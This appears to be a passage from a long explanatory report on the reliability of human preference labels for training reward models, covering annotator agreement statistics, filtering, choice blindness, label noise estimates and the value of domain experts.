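The differences in the table probably reflect how preferences were collected and which prompts were used, so the table is not a ranking of annotators. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer2-Preference come from the same project, yet unfiltered kappa is 0.1 higher for direct choices than for differences between scores. One likely reason is that scores are coarse. Wang and colleagues found that annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. The prompts also differ. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's work on harmlessness, where people can reasonably disagree about whether a model should refuse, whereas HelpSteer2's annotators were told to flag unsafe content.

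### What filtering does to kappa

HelpSteer2-Preference gives the cleanest measure of the effect of filtering, because the annotators and the question stay the same. Kappa for the raw labels was 0.489. The team then kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where those three still differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing the 22% of remaining pairs whose labels averaged about zero raised it to 0.878.

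In the team's example, four annotators give −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The closest three labels are −1, 2 and 3. Because these span four points, the team discards the pair. If five annotators instead gave −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3, the closest three would be 2, 2 and 3, and the pair would stay in the dataset as a clear preference for the second answer. The training data would not show that two of the five annotators firmly preferred the first answer.

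Keeping only the three closest labels would create agreement even if annotators chose by coin toss. When five annotators choose between A and B, at least three always match, so the retained labels always agree and kappa is 1. With four annotators, the same rule gives a kappa of 0.5. With three, no label is discarded and kappa is 0, the correct value for random choices.

The effect must be weaker in NVIDIA's data, which use a finer rating scale and have only three labels for many items. HelpSteer2 averaged 3.41 annotators per sample, but Scale AI added two annotators only when the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness, so the team had more labels to choose from on the items where annotators disagreed most.

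The filtered kappa correctly describes how consistent the remaining labels are, but the unfiltered value of 0.489 is more relevant to a buyer who wants to know how often two newly hired annotators would agree. For the HelpSteer2 scores, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791 over the whole project, through both filtering and real improvement. The final dataset left out about half of all annotations, and NVIDIA and Scale had also clarified the guidelines, for example on how to rate an answer when the prompt is unclear.

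Wang and colleagues attribute HelpSteer3-Preference's agreement score of 0.890 to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. Much the same filtering had already raised the earlier dataset's score from 0.489 to 0.843, so it probably explains most of the high agreement here too. The fair comparison is with 0.843, because the 0.878 that the team prints beside its new result leaves out pairs whose ratings average about zero, while the 0.890 includes them.

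In HelpSteer3-Preference, kappa was 0.896 for general tasks, 0.894 for science and 0.897 for code. The degree and work requirements therefore made no visible difference to agreement, though experts can agree as often as laypeople and still be right more often. About 15% of the coding annotators were in Egypt, one of the countries whose contributors Scale had wanted to exclude, according to its Bulba memos. A filtered kappa is weak evidence about any one group, but it does not support a blanket exclusion.

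### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement between annotators doesn't come from carelessness, which means that filtering it out could do harm. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about the winner, and left out pairs on which every label was a tie or a slight preference. By this count, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged, or just over 30% of the two datasets combined. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other.

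These shares depend on how many people label each pair. If 70% of people prefer one response and 30% prefer the other, at least one of three annotators would disagree with the rest 63% of the time, and at least one of four would do so 75% of the time. Part of the difference between the two datasets therefore comes from the number of annotators per pair rather than from how controversial the pairs are.

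The researchers developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
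| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
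| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and it also divides people on the sleep pair. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace, and one answer is 356 words long while the other is 53. Another user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One answer describes the server in the first person and the other displays a command prompt and waits for input, both of which are defensible readings of the request.

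The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences and that more than 75% involve factors such as complexity, length or an underspecified prompt. This is good evidence against treating every minority label as noise. The percentages are less certain because the researchers inferred the causes from the text of the pairs. Most pairs differ in length, so a dissenting label that came from a random click can easily be mistaken for a preference for short answers. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A better test would check whether the dissenting annotator makes the same choice when shown the pair again.

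Whether a preference for length is an error also depends on the instructions. The HelpSteer3 guidelines put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Length should not normally affect the ranking directly, though annotators may use it to break a tie. An annotator who chooses a longer answer despite a factual mistake has made an error under these guidelines, even if they sincerely prefer that answer.

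### What reward models do with contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. One was a regression model, which predicts an answer's helpfulness score instead of learning from comparisons. They trained it on HelpSteer2, with the annotators' scores combined into one label per answer. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points on pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators considered tied. The average gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs and 1.34 on those where annotators had strong preferences in both directions, so the model separated the answers in the most contested pairs nearly as much as in the agreed ones.

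Majority labels make this likely, because a three-to-two split looks the same in training as a unanimous vote. Yet the researchers got similar results when they trained on every individual label, so a few votes on each of many pairs evidently weren't enough for the models to learn how annotators were divided.

A single score per answer is also a poor way to represent disagreement. A small gap may mean that the answers are nearly identical or that people are evenly divided between two very different ones. The researchers' remedy is to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, each answer's reward follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the difference between two rewards is within 0.5 of zero, the model predicts a tie. From 0.5 to 1.5 it predicts a slight preference, and above that a significant one. Training matches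 these predicted proportions to the labels that annotators actually gave. The model then treats a pair as contested if

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

is low, where λ is a weight that the researchers tuned on separate data. Another version, for HelpSteer2 only, predicts how many annotators would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It treats an answer as divisive if both extremes are likely.

The researchers measured success with AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse, with 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2. The normal-distribution version reached 0.615 on MultiPref, and the version that predicts scores from 1 to 5 reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2.

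The normal-distribution version predicted annotators' choices as well as an ordinary model, with about 66% accuracy on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. The other version was about two percentage points less accurate. However, an AUROC of 0.65 still means ranking the two pairs wrongly about a third of the time. That may be good enough for selecting prompts for extra annotation, but hardly for deciding automatically which pairs have no right answer.

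Language models acting as judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner on 73.8% of the pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those where they agreed. The researchers used their score-predicting model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test set scored by such a judge. On 21 of these prompts, one model complied and another refused, and the judge chose the model that complied every time. A model trained to refuse in doubtful cases would therefore lose points for following a policy that some annotators want.

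Disagreement can also be useful in training. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use agreement as a rough indicator of how strongly people prefer an answer, and train the reward model to score two answers further apart when agreement is higher. They describe such signals as noisy, and compare them only within groups of similar comparisons. One limit of the approach is that agreement is low on pairs with strong preferences on both sides, even though nobody is indifferent.

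### When high agreement misleads

Kappa corrects for chance agreement using how often each annotator chooses A or B. This removes agreement that comes from a habit of picking the answer on the right, but not agreement that comes from a habit of picking the longer answer, because the longer answer is sometimes A and sometimes B. Two annotators who always picked the longer answer would have a kappa of 1 even if they had read neither answer.

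High agreement may partly reflect a bias that annotators share, and the HelpSteer3 data offer weak evidence of this. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the three English-language subsets and another on the multilingual subset. They tested both on RM-Bench, whose wrong answers contain small errors inserted into a strong model's text. When both answers were concise, each model preferred the correct one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, the English model fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model only to 78.3%. The English subsets had the higher kappas, at about 0.90 against 0.86, so a buyer choosing by kappa would have picked the data that produced the model more easily misled by length. This does not prove that a shared bias raised the agreement, because the prompts, languages and vendors also differed. The English model also did better on another benchmark,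 JudgeBench.

Quality control can strengthen a bias that annotators share. In HelpSteer2, Scale removed work by annotators it considered untrusted or whose agreement with others was consistently low. This catches people who click at random. But suppose that three of ten annotators check facts and the other seven go by how confident an answer sounds. On pairs where the confident answer is wrong, each fact-checker agrees with two of the nine others, while each of the rest agrees with six. A rule based on agreement would remove the fact-checkers first. Every annotation in HelpSteer2 also went through at least two human reviews, so annotators may have had an incentive to guess what reviewers like, as on Victoria's project. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has published a measurement of how much either contributes to kappa in a commercial project.

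Vendors may also train annotators to use the rating scale differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the labels from Scale's annotators cluster around "better" in both directions, while those from Translated's annotators cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared before April 2023 (ShareGPT), may have been easier, so the answers differed less.

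Neither explanation accounts for all the data. The coding prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet Scale's annotators gave strong judgements on them. HelpSteer2-Preference also used Scale's annotators, but its labels cluster around zero, like Translated's. Scale may have changed how it trained annotators between the projects, or one response may more often be clearly better when the prompt is about code. NVIDIA would have to give the same pairs to both vendors to separate the two effects.

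A habit of choosing stronger judgements affects both kappa and the reward model. It spreads the labels out, which raises the expected disagreement (D_e) and therefore kappa. From the published standard deviations, two annotators' labels seem to have been about equally far apart in the general and multilingual subsets, so the wider spread could explain the whole difference between kappas of 0.896 and 0.857. NVIDIA's preferred training method multiplies a pair's loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If one vendor's annotators say "better" where another's would say "slightly better", their pairs have twice the influence on the reward model.

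### Estimates of noise from software

Software can estimate label noise without a second annotator. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate noise at 3.58% for HelpSteer, whose labels NVIDIA bought from Scale, and 38.97% for HH-RLHF, the comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 work on a "helpful and harmless" assistant. Read as error rates, these figures would mean that Anthropic's labels were wrong about eleven times as often as HelpSteer's.

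Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, an open-source program that compares each label with a classifier's prediction and flags labels that look wrong. It flagged 1,013 of 28,264 samples in HelpSteer and 125,334 of 321,600 in HH-RLHF. These are possible errors that a person would still have to check. If most annotators share a bias, the classifier can learn it from their labels, and Cleanlab will then flag the labels of an annotator who doesn't share it.

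The two datasets also differ in their labels, which are ratings of single answers in HelpSteer and choices between two answers in HH-RLHF. Pan and colleagues' method scores answers one at a time, and their sample count for HH-RLHF is about twice the number of pairs in its public training set, so they seem to have entered each answer separately, as chosen or rejected. If so, a good answer that lost to a better one is labelled "rejected", and that label looks like a mistake.

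This alone could produce a high estimate. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and annotators always choose the better of two random answers, an answer of quality u wins with probability u. Even the best guess about whether it won, based on that answer alone, is then wrong a quarter of the time on average. A dataset with no errors could therefore contain many labels that look suspicious.

NVIDIA's training results also give reason to doubt the ranking. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which the better one is known. The model trained on HelpSteer, which had an estimated 4% noise, scored 66.1%, and the one trained on HH-RLHF scored 73.9%. The HelpSteer model scored low mainly on safety and reasoning, which HelpSteer's business-oriented prompts hardly cover, so the result reflects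 the choice of prompts as well as the quality of the labels.

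## Whether an annotator's own choices are stable

When an annotator disagrees with others, the label may reflect a stable preference or a choice they would not repeat. Distinguishing the two requires showing the same annotator the same pair of responses twice, which developers of preference datasets rarely do.

### Labelling the same pair twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test of whether annotators repeat their choices. Participants from Prolific compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The model wrote one answer with access to personal facts about the participant and the other without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% of the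 time when they had called it "slightly better".

Random clicking would have produced at most about 50%, so the participants were better than chance but not very reliable. With 75 comparisons, the margin of error on the 68% is about 11 percentage points, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to luck. The researchers still acted on that difference by dropping the slight preferences and building their reward model on 291 clear ones.

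A repeat rate of 68% can arise in very different ways. Suppose a person has a favourite in every pair and picks it with probability p each time. The chance of making the same choice twice is then

p² + (1 − p)²

which equals 0.68 at p = 0.8. One label in five would go against the person's own usual choice. But the person could also have a firm view on 36% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64/2 is also 0.68. Asking many more times would reveal a favourite in every pair in the first case, and in only about a third of pairs in the second. Two labels per pair can't show which is true.

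On average, two annotators also can't be expected to agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves. If they choose A and B equally often, a ceiling of 68% on their agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.36. Some of the disagreement that looks like a difference in preferences may therefore come from annotators whose own choices vary. The ceiling is probably higher on other tasks, such as checking whether a program runs, which depend less on taste than judging how much personal detail an answer should contain.

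*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a much better result from another repeat test. Annotators rated pairs of answers on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reversed order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original. This is a lenient standard, because two random ratings on a five-point scale are that close 52% of the time. The annotators were also apparently judging how similar the two answers were, which depends less on taste than judging which is better.

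The average of many annotators' choices can be stable even when each individual's choices are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of which advertising placements people prefer in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and estimated the preferences from each. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability was 0.975 when the adverts carried a label and 0.966 when they did not. Pooling choices averages out random variation, but it does not remove a bias that annotators share.

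### Answers with no opinion behind them

Some annotators may choose inconsistently because they had no preference to begin with. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

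Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' responses on a range, according to how much they reveal about what a person values. Non-attitudes reveal nothing, constructed preferences, formed on the spot from whatever stands out, reveal something, and genuine preferences reveal the most, though even these can be unsettled. Responses from people who misread the answer or misunderstood the task form a separate category.

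To tell these apart, the researchers propose repeating a question later, rewording it, reversing the order of the answers, and comparing a person's judgements on related questions. They suggest that someone who makes the same binary choice again only about half the time is probably producing non-attitudes. However, a careful annotator who considers both answers equally good would do the same if the form did not allow a tie. They also acknowledge that consistency tests miss people who consistently misunderstand "helpful".

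Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, a dataset built from conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Participants scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. In 44 of these pairs, the prompt, answer and model were identical. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

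The researchers selected all 44 of these cases for being inconsistent, so the cases show that odd scores exist but not how common they are. It is also unclear whether the participants gave the scores at different times. After the opening turn of a conversation, PRISM shows two samples from the same model, and short replies can easily come out identical. One of the 44 is a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", which few people would type in two separate conversations, so the participant probably saw both copies on one screen. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, which would fit a slider left at a central starting point. A score left that way is still a bad label, but it is little evidence of whether the person's preferences change from day to day.

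### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

The most quoted result in Ghafouri and colleagues' paper comes from a different dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 Prolific participants rated the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the inconsistent participants reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

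No participant rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers had to define inconsistency in another way. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each participant a and theme t

inconsistency(a, t) = variance of a's ratings within t / variance expected from a random set of a's ratings

A value of 1 means that the ratings within a theme are as scattered as a random selection of that person's ratings. The researchers split the participants at the median, then repeatedly drew five people from a pool and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50.

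Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of participants reversed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The published figure seems to combine the two counts, which together come to about 18.7%. A developer would remove only the inconsistent participants, so the relevant figure is 11.3%.

Even that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many reversals to expect from chance alone. Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, aiming for 64% of them to have a harm level between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many ratings are therefore likely to be close to the cut-off, where almost any change of panel can reverse a majority. Splitting the participants into two random halves would give a baseline, but Ghafouri and colleagues report no such comparison.

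A more basic problem with the measure is that it can penalise careful reading. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a question about prevention to a request for dangerous instructions. A participant who rates all five at 90 has no variance and looks perfectly consistent. Another who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the requests get worse looks inconsistent, but might give exactly the same ratings a week later.

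This could also explain why the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average, and why the correlation between inconsistency and average rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that unstable annotators are systematically more permissive. But people who condemn a whole theme will have lower variance and higher averages than people who distinguish between requests. A developer that filtered annotators by consistency might therefore remove some of its most attentive ones. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

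Their comparison of reworded prompts is closer to a real test of stability. On three pairs they considered equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of participants' ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0, and it is hard to defend both ratings. The overall rate is less certain because one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. In one "equivalent" pair, only one version includes a promise not to exploit the weaknesses in question, and the researchers elsewhere treat such wording as a reason for a lower rating. Harm ratings may also be unusually sensitive to wording, and these results do not measure how consistently an annotator compares two pieces of code.

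### Choice blindness

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone else reverses their choice. Psychologists call the failure to notice choice blindness. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, and people then often defended the face they had rejected.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific and had each of them pick the better answer in 20 side-by-side pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 set of comparisons. After ten of the pairs, a new page showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of those ten, the page showed the answer the participant had rejected. Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% CI 86.2% to 94.2%). Thirty-nine participants missed all four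 swaps.

One participant was asked to choose between two answers to the question of why people call Lucifer the "morning star", and chose the one that traced the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. In their explanation, the participant praised this answer for its "specific and accurate information", cited the claim about brightness, and mentioned nothing from the answer they had chosen.

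It would be wrong to infer that the original choices were random. Wu used language models to sort the explanations by the answer they described, then checked the results by hand.

| What the explanation did | Number of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the answer the participant had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the answer on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

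Of the 111 explanations that described a particular answer without reporting a swap, 62% matched the original choice, even though the other answer was on the screen. Many participants evidently remembered something about the answer they had preferred. Some probably also noticed the swap but didn't report it, since nine people who had reported nothing during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Paid workers who depend on a platform's approval have some reason not to point out its mistakes.

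The 91% also doesn't measure how often preference labels are wrong, because the participants had already made their choices and an ordinary pipeline would have stored them correctly. Wu notes that professional platforms often keep both answers visible throughout, which would make a swap easier to spot, and that professional annotators may differ from Prolific workers. The result applies more directly to software bugs that reverse labels after the annotator has chosen. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people found only months after its release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. Asking annotators to explain their recorded choices would be a poor way to catch such a bug.

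Participants' choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels 56.1% of the time, compared with about 63% for Anthropic's researchers. Wu connects this low figure to separate training runs in which reversed labels weakened a reward model. But the figure doesn't measure how often any one person would change their mind, because it reflects both the participants' and the original annotators' inconsistency, as well as real differences of opinion.

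### What a written explanation proves

Vendors often ask for a written explanation as evidence that an annotator compared the answers carefully. In the swap experiment, when participants missed a swap, their explanations did not differ in length or timing from those for their real choices. Meeting a minimum word count, like the one NVIDIA set for HelpSteer3-Preference, therefore does not show that the stated reason led to the label.

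An explanation's content is more useful than its length. A reviewer who compared each explanation with the recorded choice could have questioned 87 of the 200 swapped trials, because the participant either reported the swap or described the other answer. The 71 vague explanations wouldn't have helped the reviewer, and the 42 that described the answer on the page would have supported the wrong label. If a vendor rejected comments like "Good response. I like it", reviewers could at least check a larger share of the remaining explanations.

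An explanation is most valuable when it makes a claim that someone else can verify. If an annotator writes that one answer calls Lucifer a planet, a reviewer can confirm the error whether or not it was the annotator's real reason. The same applies to a wrong dosage or a program that crashes, but not to a comment that one answer has a warmer tone.

Wu suggests that annotators could state their criteria before they choose, which would make it harder to invent a reason that fits whatever is on the screen, but the experiment did not test this. Even a sincere reason does not show that the annotator would make the same choice next week. A vendor has to repeat some pairs to find out, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items.

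## What domain experts add in coding, mathematics and science

Spotting a wrong dosage or a missing step in a proof takes knowledge that most annotators and many reviewers don't have. This mattered less when models often produced obviously bad answers, because any attentive reader could choose the better one. As models improved, more of the remaining errors were in answers that read well, such as a calculation based on a wrong assumption or a program that fails on unusual input.

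In the version of the investigation that 凤凰网 carried, Dzieza describes a growing worry in the industry more than a year ago that chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were too unreliable to be of much use. Software was the exception, because a computer can run a program and check the result. For other kinds of work, developers have since paid billions of dollars to have professionals write down what a good result looks like.

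### When extra votes make a label worse

A buyer who can't afford experts could ask several laypeople to label the same pair and take the majority. Suppose one answer is correct and each of three annotators independently chooses it with probability p. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three annotators vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time, so the extra votes help a little. If the wrong answer contains a persuasive error and each annotator is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 42.5% of the time, which is worse than asking one person.

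| Number of annotators | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 42.5% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 40.7% |
| 17 | 80% | 34% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

On the first kind of pair, about 17 laypeople can replace an expert who is right 80% of the time, so whether to hire her depends on price. On the second kind, no number of laypeople can replace her. The buyer can't tell from the votes which kind of pair it has, because a 55% majority looks the same whether the answer it favors is right or wrong.

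Collecting one label on each of many similar pairs does not avoid the problem. If annotators choose the correct answer 45% of the time, the best-fitting reward model scores the correct answer about 0.2 lower than the wrong one, since ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ −0.2. With β = 0.1, RLHF run to its optimum would multiply the odds of the wrong answer by about 7.

People also choose winners when there is almost nothing to judge. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. More than 1,000 of the prompts were just greetings, such as "hi there". Users picked a winner on 79% of these, compared with 72.5% of all prompts. This suggests that tone or layout can decide a vote when the content gives little basis for choosing, although LMArena's voters are not hired annotators.

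### Experts and laypeople on the same answers

An older experiment suggests that 60% and 45% are plausible. For *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), GPT-4 wrote twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some were correct, some contained factual errors and some imitated a learner's English, with each type written at about 100 words and about 50. The researchers edited answers that lacked the intended errors. They had 377 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compare the versions in pairs, while 20 "experts" judged 200 of the 5,280 pairs.

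Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A tie counts as half a win, and a version's expected score against another is 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)), where the gap is its rating minus the other's.

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
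| Several major factual errors, short | 937 | 832 |

Crowd workers rated the long answers with major errors slightly above the short correct ones. By the formula, a short correct answer would score 42% against a long one with major errors with the crowd, but 69% with the experts. Between two long answers, the correct one would score 59% with the crowd and 83% with the experts. The experts' figures are less precise because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

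The errors weren't subtle, though. Readers didn't need a degree to doubt the answer that recommended coping with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The experts qualified by having a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and the researchers deliberately left out questions that required specialist knowledge. The experiment therefore mostly compares careful readers with less careful ones. Even in a second round that asked for separate accuracy ratings, crowd workers rated short answers with major errors (955) about the same as short correct ones (963), while the experts rated them 253 points apart.

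People who call themselves experts are not always better at a task than those who don't. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" in a text referred to one person or several. On Prolific, native speakers who declared expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who did not. Local students with relevant training reached 80.8%, although English was their second language. The researchers suspect that Prolific's question about expertise didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. The crowd workers may also have paid less attention, which the researchers mention as a risk of crowdsourcing.

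The best public source on expert preference labels is MultiPref, in which two ordinary crowd workers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field labelled every pair of responses (Kaufmann et al.). *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where the crowd workers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. The groups disagreed on 23.6% of these pairs, counting those that only one group called a tie, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

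These pairs have no independent answer key, so the comparison does not show that the experts were right. It may not even show an effect of expertise. Jha also examined MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and outside experts labelled the same items. The two groups chose opposite winners on 8.5% of comparable items, almost as often as MultiPref's experts and crowd workers did.

Some of the disagreement between the groups must also be due to chance. Four annotators can split two against two in three ways, so a third of such splits would set the experts against the crowd workers even if their degrees made no difference. Jha does not report how often the annotators split this way.

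The choice of annotators did not change the ranking of the six models in MultiPref, because the reversals largely cancelled out. Jha suspects that reward models would be more sensitive because they learn from individual pairs, but did not train any. A reward model pools similar pairs, so only consistent differences between the two groups should affect it much.

Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, trained models on expert and lay labels for a task other than preference annotation. Annotators marked the phrases in medical abstracts that described a trial's participants, treatments and outcomes. Agreement, measured as a correlation, was between 0.57 and 0.74 among people with advanced medical training, depending on the type of phrase, and between 0.41 and 0.52 among crowd workers. The crowd workers were usually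 right about the phrases they marked, but they missed many others. A model trained on their labels worked reasonably well, and markedly fewer expert labels produced similar performance.

Even that advantage depends on who counts as an expert. Earlier research found no clear benefit, partly, according to Yang, Tar and colleagues, because it used medical students and easier tasks. Finding a phrase in an abstract also has a much clearer right answer than choosing between two explanations.

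None of these studies separates the effect of expertise from the effects of pay, time and screening. No public study appears to have trained separate reward models on expert and lay preference labels for the same pairs under equal conditions. Such a study would give both groups the same hourly pay, time limit and attention checks, and would test both reward models on answers whose correctness is known. The MultiPref labels could be used for a rough version, although they were not collected under equal conditions. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, but they drew one label per pair at random from all four annotators, which mixed expert and lay labels.

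### Experts at $250 an hour

High pay and subject knowledge don't guarantee consistent judgements. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) describes a test set that a team at Meta built for reward models that handle images as well as text. The team hired annotators through Surge AI at $250 an hour, recruiting for general topics, mathematics and each of 30 college subjects. Three annotators judged each of the longer answers, which had no ready-made labels.

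In the pilot rounds, all three gave the same yes-or-no verdict on an answer's correctness 61% of the time. Three coin tosses match 25% of the time. If each annotator is independently right with probability p, the chance of a unanimous verdict is

1 − 3p(1 − p)

which equals 0.61 at p = 0.85. On this simple model, about 15% of the experts' individual verdicts were wrong.

Some annotators had been marking answers down over details that were unclear in the picture, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The team then rewrote the instructions to tell annotators to look for major errors and omissions, and to explain what counted as major. Unanimous verdicts rose to 75%, which corresponds to p = 0.91. Much of the apparent error had therefore come from uncertainty about what to count as an error, which better-qualified annotators would not have removed. Part of the improvement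 may also have come from the task becoming easier, since annotators no longer had to settle the unclear details.

The project had no lay group for comparison, so its results don't show how much of the agreement was due to expertise. The responses the experts rejected are stronger evidence of their value. For the college-subject and mathematics questions, the team used an answer key to find responses with a correct final answer, then asked the experts to check the reasoning. The experts found so many flawed responses that the team dropped 40% of the samples. A program that checked only final answers would have accepted all of these responses. They came from models available in late 2024, and the share may well be lower for current models.

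### From choosing answers to writing problems

In code and mathematics, developers can often train models without preference labels. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem many times, and the developer rewards the attempts that pass tests or match a known answer. A confident tone doesn't help a program pass its tests, so this training avoids the persuasive errors that mislead lay voters. Developers still need people to write the problems, answer keys and tests.

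Problems written by experts have to be hard, but the model must sometimes solve them. According to *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, a Surge AI paper (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), models learn nothing from tasks they always pass or always fail. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that ten attempts all have the same result is p¹⁰ + (1 − p)¹⁰, which is about 3% when p is 0.3 and 90% when p is 0.01. A developer therefore usually can't yet use a problem that the model almost never solves for training that depends on a mix of passes and failures.

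Vendors ask for "stumpers", requests that make a model fail, and the workers who spoke to Dzieza found them difficult to write. A model that can solve advanced physics problems may still tell a traveller to change between two railway lines that don't connect, but an expert has to try many requests to find such a weakness. Mercor also organises professionals into teams that act out a business. One team might invent a mining company considering a move into data centres and write a hundred or more emails, forecasts and meeting minutes for it. Another team then uses these files to set tasks that the model fails.

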